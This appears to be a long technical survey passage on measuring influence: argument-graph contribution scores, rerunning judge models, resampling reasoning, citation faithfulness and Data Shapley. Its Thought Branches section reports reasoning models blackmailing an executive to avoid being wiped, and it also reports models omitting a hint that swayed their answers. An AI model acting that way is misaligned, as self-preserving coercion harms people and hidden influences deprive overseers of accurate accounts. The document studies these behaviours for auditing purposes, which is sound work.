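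In this example, the topic starts with a strength of 0.5, and arguments a, b and c start at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Argument a supports the topic, b attacks it, and c attacks b. Nothing attacks or supports a or c, so they keep their initial strengths. For b, f = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so its final strength is 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. For the topic, f = (1 − 0.3) − (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Together, the three arguments raise the topic's strength by 0.25.

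The calculation starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and works towards the topic. If arguments attack each other in a loop, there is no such starting point, and with some rules the strengths never settle on fixed values.

### Four ways to score an argument

Kampik and colleagues study four ways of measuring how much one argument contributes to the topic:

- *Removal* is the topic's final strength minus what it would be without the argument, as in a leave-one-out score.
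- *Intrinsic removal* does the same after cutting every link that leads into the argument, so the argument acts at its initial strength.
- The *gradient* is the rate at which the topic's final strength rises as the argument's initial strength increases slightly.
- The *Shapley* score averages the argument's effect over every order of adding the arguments.

| Score | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
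| Removal | +0.40 | −0.15 | +0.15 | +0.40 |
| Intrinsic removal | +0.40 | −0.30 | +0.15 | +0.25 |
| Gradient | +0.50 | −0.25 | +0.30 | +0.55 |
| Shapley | +0.40 | −0.225 | +0.075 | +0.25 |

The removal scores sum to 0.40, although the topic rose by only 0.25, because they count the rebuttal, c, twice. Without c, the objection b would lower the topic by 0.30, and c halves that. Removal gives c +0.15 for this effect and also reduces b's penalty from 0.30 to 0.15. Intrinsic removal gives b the full −0.30, and Shapley splits the 0.15 equally between b and c.

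To compare the four scores in general, Kampik and colleagues define principles that a score might satisfy. This table shows the results for DF-QuAD. "No" means the score breaks the principle in at least one graph.

| Principle | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directionality: an argument with no path to the topic scores 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contribution existence: if the topic's strength changed, some argument has a nonzero score | no | no | no | yes |
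| Quantitative contribution existence: the scores sum to the change | no | no | no | yes |
| Counterfactuality: the sign of the score matches the effect of deleting the argument | yes | no | no | no |
| Local faithfulness: the sign of the score matches the effect of making the argument slightly stronger | no | no | yes | no |

The intrinsic removal scores sum correctly in our example only because the graph is simple. Suppose instead that two arguments of strength 1 both attack a topic that starts at 0.5. Either attacker alone would bring the topic down to 0, so every score except Shapley is 0 for both attackers, while Shapley gives each −0.25. This is the same problem as with the inspection report and the news article.

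Another rule, quadratic energy, adds the strengths of supporters and subtracts those of attackers, so an extra attacker always has some effect, though it can be tiny. With ten full-strength supporters and a topic that starts at 0.5, each supporter has a Shapley score of about 0.05 and a removal score of about 0.001.

No score can satisfy both counterfactuality and local faithfulness in every graph. Kampik and colleagues show this with an argument e that supports three others, of which one supports the topic and two attack it. The three have no strength of their own, and the topic starts at 0.5. If e has a strength of 0.8, the topic's final strength is 0.42, so deleting e would raise it to 0.5. But strengthening e to 0.9 would also raise it, to 0.455, because the supporter comes closer to cancelling the two attackers as e approaches full strength. Someone deciding whether to withdraw e from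 a case should use the removal score, and someone deciding whether to find more evidence for e should use the gradient.

The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of score. With quadratic energy, the topic in the same bridge debate ends at 0.55 instead of 0.75. The removal scores become +0.14 for a and −0.15 for b, so the objection about the hospital narrowly replaces the cracks as the most influential argument.

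### Groups, contrasts and changes of mind

In a debate, we may want to score everything one side said. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2025) extends the scores to groups of arguments. It shows that two arguments can each have a negative removal score while the pair has a positive one. This could happen if both make the same strong point but each also invites a separate objection. Deleting one argument would remove its objection and keep the point, but deleting both would lose the point. Adding up a debater's individual scores can therefore give the wrong sign.

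Another extension deals with questions like "why this conclusion instead of that one?" Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, subtract an argument's score for one conclusion from its score for the other. In their medical example, asthma counts against both antiviral drugs and antibiotics, so it hardly matters to the choice between them. A high white blood cell count has little effect on the case for antivirals but favours antibiotics, so it counts strongly against choosing antivirals over antibiotics.

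They also tried this on a small neural network that predicts whether a defendant's risk of reoffending is low, medium or high. They had altered the training labels to make the network biased against African-American defendants, then converted the network into an argument graph. In 141 cases, changing only the defendant's race changed the prediction from medium to low. When they used gradient scores to explain "why medium?" in these cases, race ranked 5.16 on average among the eight inputs. When they used them to explain "why medium and not low?", it ranked 2.62 on average. This is a large improvement, but race often still didn't rank first, even though these cases were chosen because race was decisive. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in an input, and changing a defendant's recorded race is a large change.

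Someone who disputes a decision may want to know what would have to change for it to come out differently. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for small changes to the initial strengths that would put the conclusions in a different order. Suppose the city closes the bridge only if the topic's final strength is above 0.5. To keep the bridge open, the strength of a would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Changing b alone wouldn't be enough, because the topic would still be at 0.65 with b at full strength. An opponent of the closure would therefore do better to dispute the cracks than to talk more about the hospital. The paper's search method often succeeds on small layered graphs, but in many settings it isn't guaranteed to find an answer even if one exists.

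If several arguments arrive at once and the conclusion changes, more than one of them may have been enough to change it. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2024), in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, give the example of an agent that prefers selling a commodity to buying it. Then an old argument for buying gets stronger, a new argument against selling appears, and so does a third argument, which weakens the old one. Either of the first two changes would have ended the preference for selling, so each is a *sufficient* explanation, and at least one of them was *necessary*. Only the new argument against selling is a *counterfactual* explanation, because undoing that change alone restores the preference.

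### Does the graph describe the model?

All these scores are exact for the graph. Whether they also apply to a language model depends on where the graph came from and what role it plays in the decision.

Often one language model draws the graph and another checks it. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) report that a model acting as reviewer caught nearly all structural defects, such as arguments that support each other in a circle. But it also flagged defects in almost one in ten correct graphs and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical inputs. They recommend running ordinary software checks first, since these find structural defects exactly and much faster. But a graph can pass every structural check and still misrepresent what the speakers meant.

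Some systems choose their answer from the graph, which avoids the question of whether the graph matches the model's reasoning. In *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), several copies of a language model act as experts. Each proposes an answer, and the experts then write arguments for and against the answers. A coordinating model gives every argument an initial strength, and software filters out near-duplicates. DF-QuAD then computes a final strength for each answer, and the system chooses the strongest. To score an argument, ARGORA cuts the link from it to the argument or answer it addresses, which also disconnects any replies to it, and recalculates the final strengths.

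ARGORA can also override the graph's answer. The coordinating model picks an answer from the agents' answers and a shortened transcript, without seeing the graph or its strengths. If its answer differs from the graph's and its confidence is high enough, ARGORA looks for a single link whose deletion would make the graph produce the model's answer. If deleting that link changes the graph little enough, ARGORA adopts the new answer.

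Jin and colleagues tested ARGORA with three GPT-4o-mini experts on seven benchmarks. This table compares its accuracy with a majority vote of three separate answers to a similar prompt:

| Benchmark | Majority vote | ARGORA's graph | After overruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 61.8% | 63.8% | 63.6% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 81.2% | 81.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 82.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
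| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 45.9% | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 63.2% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| MuSR (object placement) | 51.1% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| MuSR (team allocation) | 53.2% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

ARGORA's gains are modest except on TruthfulQA, and its discussion takes more model calls than three separate answers. On MedQA, a majority vote with a simpler prompt scored 82.2%, slightly better than ARGORA. In object placement, the graph replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse when the experts disagreed.

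In a separate trial, ARGORA with three small Qwen models recognized that a report of a ransomware attack was fabricated. GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and one Qwen model on its own all called it real. This is a single case, and like the benchmarks, it tests ARGORA's answers, not its argument scores.

When ARGORA takes its answer from the graph, its scores correctly show what the calculation would have given without a particular link. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are internal to the graph. The scores don't explain why the coordinating model gave one argument 0.8 and another 0.3, or what the experts would have written if nobody had raised the first point. They explain even less about the verdict when ARGORA overrules the graph. In that case, ARGORA identifies a link whose removal would have changed the graph's answer to match the coordinating model's. That model chose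 its answer without access to the graph, so the link may have nothing to do with its choice.

Similar systems include ArgEval, described in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026). The paper contrasts a model's written reasoning, which can leave out factors that affected the answer, with explanations taken from a graph. The contrast is fair when the graph makes the decision, but a graph drawn afterwards to explain a judge model's verdict could also leave out such factors.

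We can test whether a judge model that reads a debate as plain text weighs arguments the way a graph-based method does. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave four models debates with the links between arguments removed and asked them to rank the arguments by strength. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, all old by now. The researchers compared these rankings with those that QuAD, an earlier relative of DF-QuAD, produced from the full graphs. They used 19 short debates from an online collection and the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury.

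With a plain prompt, the average correlation was only 0.11 on both sets. The best prompts, which included worked examples showing which arguments attacked or supported which, raised it to 0.46 on the short debates and 0.35 on the play. With these prompts, the correlation was lower in longer debates, falling from 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments to about 0.3 for the acts with 33 and 39.

These results don't show that the models judged badly, because the reference ranking ignores whether an argument is any good. The debates came without initial strengths, so Sanayei and colleagues set them all to 0.5, which left the ranking to depend only on the links between arguments. A model would therefore lose points for marking down a silly argument that nobody had answered. The models also ranked arguments without deciding who won, so the test can't show which arguments would have changed a verdict.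 It does show that we can't assume a graph like this describes how a judge model weighs a debate.

### Rerunning the judge

The direct way to find out what a verdict depends on is to edit the transcript and run the judge again. We can exclude transcripts that contain a reply to a missing argument. In the bridge debate, this rules out the two subsets that contain c without b and leaves six. We can then average over only the orders in which b comes before c, just as we earlier counted only the orders in which a cause comes before its effect. If the judge's probabilities matched the graph's strengths, the scores would be +0.40, −0.30 and +0.15, the same as the intrinsic removal scores.

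These scores are evidence about the judge itself if we do enough runs and control for the order of the speeches. But they don't show which feature of a speech moved the judge. Deleting b removes its point about the hospital but also shortens that side's case. Replacing b with an equally long speech that makes no relevant point would help separate the two effects.

Removing whole rounds from the end of a debate is simpler, because no later speech refers to them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another argued for or against it, and a weaker judge model decided whether it was correct. Removing the rebuttals and keeping only the opening positions made no measurable difference to the judge's average performance, but the rebuttals could still have corrected some verdicts and spoiled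 about as many others. An auditor who wants to know whether a rebuttal changed a particular verdict therefore has to rerun that debate without it.

Editing a finished transcript also leaves the later speeches unchanged, although the speakers might have said something else without an earlier argument. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the conversation continue. It gives Shapley scores to an AI agent's remarks in conversations such as negotiations. For each of up to 200 subsets of the remarks, it keeps those remarks and the partner's replies to them, has two models carry on the conversation to the end, and has a model grade the outcome. It does this twice per subset and estimates the scores with Kernel SHAP.

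Feng and colleagues use the scores to train agents. On 14 difficult scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 7.18 out of 10 for achieving its goals. A method in which a language model reads the conversation and assigns credit directly got 6.68, and GPT-4o itself got 6.97. These results suggest that the scores are useful for training, but they don't show that each score is accurate.

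SAVOIR's scores also measure how much a remark improves the way a conversation is likely to go from there, whereas the official wants to know how much it affected the outcome of the conversation that took place. If we deleted the argument about the cracks and let the debate continue, someone would probably bring up the cracks later. The argument would then get a low score even if the original verdict depended on it completely. The scores also combine the effects of a remark and the reply to it, because SAVOIR keeps or removes them together.

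Rerunning uses a lot of compute. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids it for teams of AI agents by using a single recorded run. A language model helps trace which agents' contributions led to each part of the result that earned points, and the method calculates Shapley scores from the resulting graph. The paper proves that these scores equal ordinary Shapley values under certain conditions. But their accuracy depends on the language model's judgment of what led to what, which the paper checks separately with counterfactual tests.

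We can check an argument graph against a judge in the same way. The graph of the bridge debate predicts that "close" will become less likely if we delete only c, and more likely if we delete both b and c. If the judge's probabilities don't move in those directions, the graph is wrong about that judge, even if it represents the debate well.

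## Comparing measured influence with the reasons the model gives

The official in the bridge case could read the judge model's own account of its verdict, which requires no extra runs. The model might write out its reasoning first, cite the inspection report, or end with a line naming the sources it relied on. But the model generates these accounts as it generates any other text, so they can leave out something that changed the verdict or credit something that didn't. To check an account, we have to measure separately what the verdict depended on and compare the two.

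### Resampling the reasoning

Deleting one sentence from finished reasoning is a poor test of that sentence's influence, because the later text may already contain its result. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes an attempt to delete single steps or replace them with filler. The model could still recover the right answer from the remaining steps when an important one was missing.

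Another approach is to interrupt the model after each sentence of its reasoning and make it answer immediately. This underestimates the influence of early steps when the answer depends on something the model always works out later, because the forced answers stay wrong until the model has worked it out.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model finish instead. They cut the reasoning just before a sentence S, have the model write 100 new continuations and record the final answers. Then they do the same from just after S. Some continuations in the first batch start with a sentence T that means much the same as S, so the researchers keep only those in which T is clearly different, judging by the two sentences' embeddings. The *counterfactual importance* of S is

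D[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

where p(A) is the distribution of answers with S in place and p(A′ | T ≉ S) is the distribution when a different sentence replaces it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose the judge model writes "The log shows that repairs are overdue" and then gives the verdict "close" in 90% of continuations. If a different sentence replaces that one, the model gives this verdict in 60%. The original sentence's importance is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

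Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The model's chance of ending with the right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it set out to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal this turning point.

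Across all the problems, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had higher counterfactual importance than calculations, but calculations scored higher when importance was measured with forced answers. Measuring counterfactual importance takes a lot of compute. The average piece of reasoning had 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations for each sentence means more than 14,000 in total.

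### Ideas that come back

If we replace the judge model's sentence about overdue repairs, the model may make the same point three sentences later, because the maintenance log is still in its prompt. The replaced sentence then scores near zero, as does a deleted argument that comes up again when a debate continues.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that this happens often enough to distort the scores. They look for the closest match to the deleted sentence in the new continuation, resample from that point, and repeat until no close match turns up. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's *resilience*. They then recompute its importance using only continuations in which the idea never comes back:

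D[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ S for every later sentence j) ‖ p(A) ]

Here the Tⱼ include the replacement sentence itself. The correction has a drawback, because continuations that never mention overdue repairs may be unusual in other ways. For example, the model may already have been heading for a different verdict that didn't depend on the repairs.

Macar and colleagues applied the corrected measure to a test scenario in which an AI assistant reading company emails learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Four open reasoning models sometimes blackmailed the executive, and their reasoning included sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." With the uncorrected measure, every type of sentence looked about equally important. With the corrected one, planning sentences stood out and self-preservation sentences scored only 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two outcomes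 near 50%, those scores correspond to a change in probability of about 2 to 4 percentage points.

This suggests that the sentences about survival did little to cause the blackmail. The threat of being wiped may still have had an effect, because the emails announcing the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout.

The same study shows why the replacement text should come from the model itself. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had almost no effect when inserted into the reasoning, and neither did similar sentences from other models. Sentences that the model had generated at that point in the reasoning had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail completely.

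A model's reasoning can also omit something that influenced its answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and selected 40 cases where it gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first few sentences of that reasoning into a prompt with no hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The model also wrote "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, 30% less often when it had a hint. Someone checking the reasoning for a single false step might find nothing, because the hint had influenced many small choices about what to recall and when to double-check.

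### Steps that look important

Could a careful reader tell which steps mattered just from the text? Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared what other models judged important with what resampling showed. They measure a step by its *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning:

advantage = P(original answer | reasoning up to and including the step) − P(original answer | reasoning before the step)

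They prefer this measure to the divergence used in *Thought Anchors* because it shows whether a step moved the model towards its answer or away from it. It also avoids filtering the continuations, which can leave very few of them when the model nearly always writes the same thing next.

A sentence's advantage, unlike the effect of replacing it, depends on how likely the model was to write it. If the judge model would have written the sentence about overdue repairs in half of its continuations, its chance of "close" before the sentence is halfway between 0.60 (without it) and 0.90 (with it), or 0.75. The advantage is then 0.15, half the effect of replacing the sentence. If the model would always have written the sentence, the advantage is zero, even if the verdict depends heavily on it.

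In two steps of one geometry solution, the model began with "Alternatively, maybe" and proposed looking for a mistake. One step did not change the chance of the final answer. The other, which led the model to a sign error, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 0.10. In the main test, on mathematics problems solved by a small Qwen model, about 2% of steps qualified. The best judge model ranked steps better than chance, but its score was about a ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise.

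Training models to find consequential steps helped, mostly when the solution was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential in wrong solutions, compared with 8–16% in right ones. Du and colleagues suspect that this is partly because wrong solutions are an easier test, since the decisive step is often the one that states the wrong answer. Judges improved with size, and the largest had 32 billion parameters, so a frontier model might do better. Size made little difference among the trained models, though.

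Du and colleagues also tested prompts that hinted at an answer. With the hint, 15% of responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with 58% without it, so the hint apparently settled most answers before the reasoning began. This is compatible with the gradual effect in *Thought Branches* because the two experiments treated the hint differently. Du and colleagues left it in the prompt while resampling, so their result shows how little the reasoning added to the hint. Macar and colleagues removed it, which shows how much of the hint's effect the reasoning could carry by itself.

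### Citations

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document it names both supports the statement and helped cause it, so a post-rationalized citation is unfaithful even when it is correct. One testable consequence is that adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not move a faithful citation to a different document if the answer stays the same.

In their experiment with Command R+, described earlier, the citation often did move. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. They copied four consecutive words from each cited sentence in an answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. After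 they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% and 14.8% of sentences on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia. The rate was 9.1% on a third set and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

Khan and Bhuyan also ran the same prompts without the planted words, a control that the original experiment lacked. In the main test, this restores the original prompt, so the control rate is zero. The control matters more for passages that the model had already cited for some other sentence. If any citation of the altered passage counts, the rate is 79–90%, but it is 100% with nothing planted, so the planted words don't explain the high rate. Counting only citations attached to the right sentence gives 11–20%.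 Wallat and colleagues had reported 55% for documents of this kind, without a control.

Their figure for relevant but uncited documents, 57%, is also far above 14%. Part of the gap arises because they counted only answers that repeated the planted phrase. Qwen's answers repeat the four words 60–74% of the time even with nothing planted, so the same filter could raise 14% to at most about 23%. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the models and set-ups.

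Neither experiment measures unfaithful citation directly. The model may have used the Ledger article the first time and only been careless about where it put the citation the second time. Conversely, a model that answered from memory could pass by leaving its citation where it was. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the prompt told the model to use only the passages, and the cartoon summary did contain the planted words, so citing it could count as following instructions. They haven't checked by hand how often that explanation fits.

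The false-date test by Abbas and colleagues is closer to the definition because it changes the fact itself. Software that only checks whether the passage supports the statement would accept a citation even if the model had answered from memory.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewards an agent when an automatic checker confirms its final answer. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more. The result makes sense, because an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward. But the agents had to work from five fixed passages, so they might cite differently when they search for themselves.

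van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, copied internal activations from one run into the other, and measured how much this changed the model's tendency to start a citation. The decision relied heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. When they amplified the components involved in citing, over 90% of missing citations appeared and the answers hardly changed.

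They argue that we can't judge faithfulness without looking inside the model. We do need to look inside to learn how the model came to cite a document, but reruns are enough to find out whether the answer depends on that document. The evidence about the mechanism also comes from one small model answering questions about single facts.

### Statements of reliance

We can also ask the model what its answer relied on. Zhou and colleagues had models end each answer with a line beginning "RELIED ON", listing any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". They checked this line with the removal test described at the start, which counts a suggestion as influential if the model adopts it but rarely gives the same answer in four reruns without it.

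Their measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of how often the model credits influential suggestions and how often it doesn't credit the others. A model that always writes "none" scores 0.50, as does one that always credits the suggestion.

Eleven frontier models, tested in October 2026 on 1,708 questions, scored between 0.50 and 0.66. This table shows some of them, with a small open model for comparison:

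| Model | Credits the suggestion when influential | Credits it when not influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with CREDIT | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

One remedy is to train a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, as Zhou and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B. On a smaller test set, the trained model's reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final answer stayed at 0.50, so a user who sees only the answer would be no better informed.

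CREDIT, their own method, trains the final statement directly. The model answers a question, the removal test shows whether the supplied information influenced the answer, and software replaces the "RELIED ON" line with a correct one. The researchers then fine-tune the model on these corrected responses, leaving its reasoning and answers as they were. Across four open models, balanced accuracy on the test set rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training on shuffled labels left Qwen3-8B at 0.50, so the improvement didn't come from learning the format.

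A trivial rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it already scores 0.76 to 0.89 for the three main models, because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer on their own. The rule treats all matching answers the same, so it can't score above 0.50 on those answers alone. After CREDIT training, the three models scored 0.74 to 0.82 on them, so they had learned more than to check whether the answer matched the suggestion.

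Trained models still made mistakes. Zhou and colleagues looked at 50 cases in which a trained model wrongly credited the information, and in 48 of them the model would have given the same answer without it. In an example of the opposite error, a user suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*. The model answered J.R. Ewing and wrote "RELIED ON: none", but in all four reruns without the suggestion it correctly answered Bobby Ewing.

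The training carried over only partly to other kinds of information. It hardly helped with answers placed in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. When the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, the three main models had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 to 0.79. All four trained models were small, and most of the tests used questions with one short answer.

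The labels have the same limits as the removal test, which measures changes in the answer, not what happens inside the model. A good score also doesn't show that a model can observe its own workings, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it does. The model may have learned which questions it tends to be swayed on. A simple classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer could partly predict which suggestions were influential.

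### When the account and the measurement disagree

Suppose the judge model writes that it relied on the inspection report, but deleting the report doesn't change the verdict. The model's statement could still be true, because the news article contains the same finding. An auditor may conclude that the verdict didn't depend on the report alone, but not that the model didn't use it. Before treating the mismatch as an error in the model's account, the auditor should also delete any other sources that repeat the finding, and check whether the model gives the same verdict with no sources.

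A reason that appears in the model's reasoning but has no measured effect may be an afterthought. But if the measure is advantage, the reason may also be a necessary step that the model was certain to take, so the auditor should also replace the step and make sure the idea doesn't reappear.

The auditor can draw a firmer conclusion when the model leaves out something whose removal reliably changes the verdict. That account is incomplete, whatever happened inside the model, but the model may not have concealed anything. In 32 of the 50 omissions that Zhou and colleagues examined, the model presented the adopted answer as its own knowledge, typically after arguing for it in its reasoning.

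A harder case is when the model's reasoning names the source but its final line doesn't. In one example, a trained model took a wrong answer, Fidel Castro, from a tag attached to the question. Its reasoning named the tag as its source, but its final line read "none". Even this contradiction may be a side effect of training, because CREDIT corrects only the final line. Such contradictions rose from 2% to 26% of the responses in which the reasoning had drafted a statement.

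The reasons a model gives can also agree with measured influence without being informative. Claude Opus 5.5's answer depended on the user's suggestion in 126 of about 3,400 cases, or 3.7%. When it didn't credit the suggestion, the rate was still about 3.4%, so the lack of credit gave the user almost no information about whether the suggestion had affected the answer. When it did credit the suggestion, the answer depended on it only about one time in six.

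Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that statements of reliance supplement reruns in high-stakes settings rather than replace them. Reruns also have limits. The researchers' test takes four extra answers per item, and more for items that matter only in combination. It is also hard to remove a system prompt or an agent's earlier search results without changing the task. An auditor who has only the model's account should say so and give that model's measured error rate on similar questions.

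## Valuing training data with the Shapley value

So far we have changed the prompt and kept the model the same, but to score training examples we have to change the model. The items are now training examples, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S, so computing each v(S) takes a whole training run. Performance usually means accuracy on *validation data*, which are examples kept out of training.

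Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, named the resulting scores Data Shapley. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* proposed the same idea that year. Payment for data motivated both papers, though Ghorbani and Zou don't propose that payments exactly match the scores.

The Shapley value of training data depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient records from 22 British health centres for predicting ten kinds of cancer, using three types of model. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the centres was between 0.32 and 0.52, depending on the pair. For one cancer it was −0.17, so the centres that were more useful for one model tended to be slightly less useful for another.

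### Estimating the values by retraining

Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by adding training examples in random orders and training a new model after each addition. They stop each order once performance is within a set tolerance of the full model's, and count the remaining examples' contributions in that order as zero. They set the tolerance by measuring how much one model's performance varies when the test data is resampled, since smaller changes are hard to tell from noise. On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 examples, small enough to compute exact values, the estimates had a correlation of 0.984 to 0.995 with the exact values. On larger datasets, stopping every order after a quarter of the examples gave rankings that had a correlation of about 0.8 with those from complete orders.

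Even with that shortcut, valuing 1,000 examples takes 250 training runs per order, or 25,000 runs for 100 orders. This is manageable for a small classifier that trains in a fraction of a second.

The scores were good at finding bad data. In one test, 600 of 3,000 emails had the wrong label (spam or not spam). Checking emails from the lowest Shapley value upwards found the mislabelled ones sooner than checking by leave-one-out score. In another test, Ghorbani and Zou trained a classifier on 1,155 pictures of skin lesions from a Google image search and valued each picture by how much it helped with images that experts had taken and labelled. Deleting the pictures with negative values and giving more weight to those with high values raised accuracy on other expert images from 29.6% to 37.8%.

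### An exact shortcut for nearest-neighbour models

A K-nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and labels a new case using the K stored examples most like it. In *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) found a way to compute exact Shapley values for this model with little more work than sorting the examples by distance.

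Take one test case and number the N training examples from nearest to farthest. Let rᵢ be 1 if example i has the right label for the test case and 0 if it doesn't. The value v(S) is the number of right labels among the K nearest examples in S, divided by K. If N is at least K, the Shapley values are

s_N = r_N / N

sᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ + [(rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁) / K] × [min(K, i) / i]

Suppose K = 1 and there are three training examples, labelled right, wrong and right in order of distance. We start with the farthest:

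- s₃ = 1/3
- s₂ = 1/3 + (0 − 1) × 1/2 = −1/6
- s₁ = −1/6 + (1 − 0) × 1/1 = 5/6

The values sum to 1, because the model with all three examples gets the test case right. (TokenShapley, the method for scoring single words, uses this algorithm, and these are the values it gave the three entries about the bridge.)

The shortcut works because adjacent examples in the list, i and i + 1, are almost interchangeable. Swapping one for the other changes the prediction only if their labels differ and fewer than K of the i − 1 closer examples are already present. When examples are added in random order, the second condition holds with probability min(K, i)/i, the last factor in the formula.

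We average the values when there are several test cases. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to 10 million training examples. The exact method was up to a thousand times as fast as sampling random orders.

The formula gives an empty training set a value of 0, but a guess between two labels is right half the time. Wang and Jia (2023) corrected this in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* and also fixed the value of sets with fewer than K examples. With the correction, our three values become 2/3, −1/3 and 1/6, which sum to 1/2, the improvement over guessing. The new version was better at finding mislabelled examples on most of the datasets they tried.

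Nearest neighbours was the only common type of model for which researchers knew of a fast, exact way to calculate Shapley values. They have therefore used it as a stand-in for larger models, but the resulting values describe how much each training example contributes to the nearest-neighbour model rather than to the larger one.

### Training noise and Data Banzhaf

Training a neural network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the software processes the examples in random batches. *Data Banzhaf* measures how this affects the scores by valuing images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Shapley values, so a second run would have produced an almost unrelated ranking.

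One remedy is to define v(S) as the average performance over many training runs on S, which multiplies the amount of training required. The paper instead recommends the Banzhaf value, which gives the most robust rankings of any semivalue. Robustness here is the smallest total error in the v(S) values that could reverse the order of two examples that the true v(S) values clearly separate.

The Banzhaf value does well because random errors in measured accuracy affect it less. Suppose we train one model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten examples, and each measured accuracy has an independent random error of one percentage point. The typical error is then 1.4 points in a leave-one-out score, 0.22 in a Shapley value and 0.06 in a Banzhaf value. The Shapley value puts a tenth of its weight on one comparison, between no examples and the scored example alone, and another tenth on the comparison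 that leave-one-out uses. An unlucky training run in either comparison can therefore change the score a lot. The Banzhaf value spreads its weight evenly over 512 comparisons.

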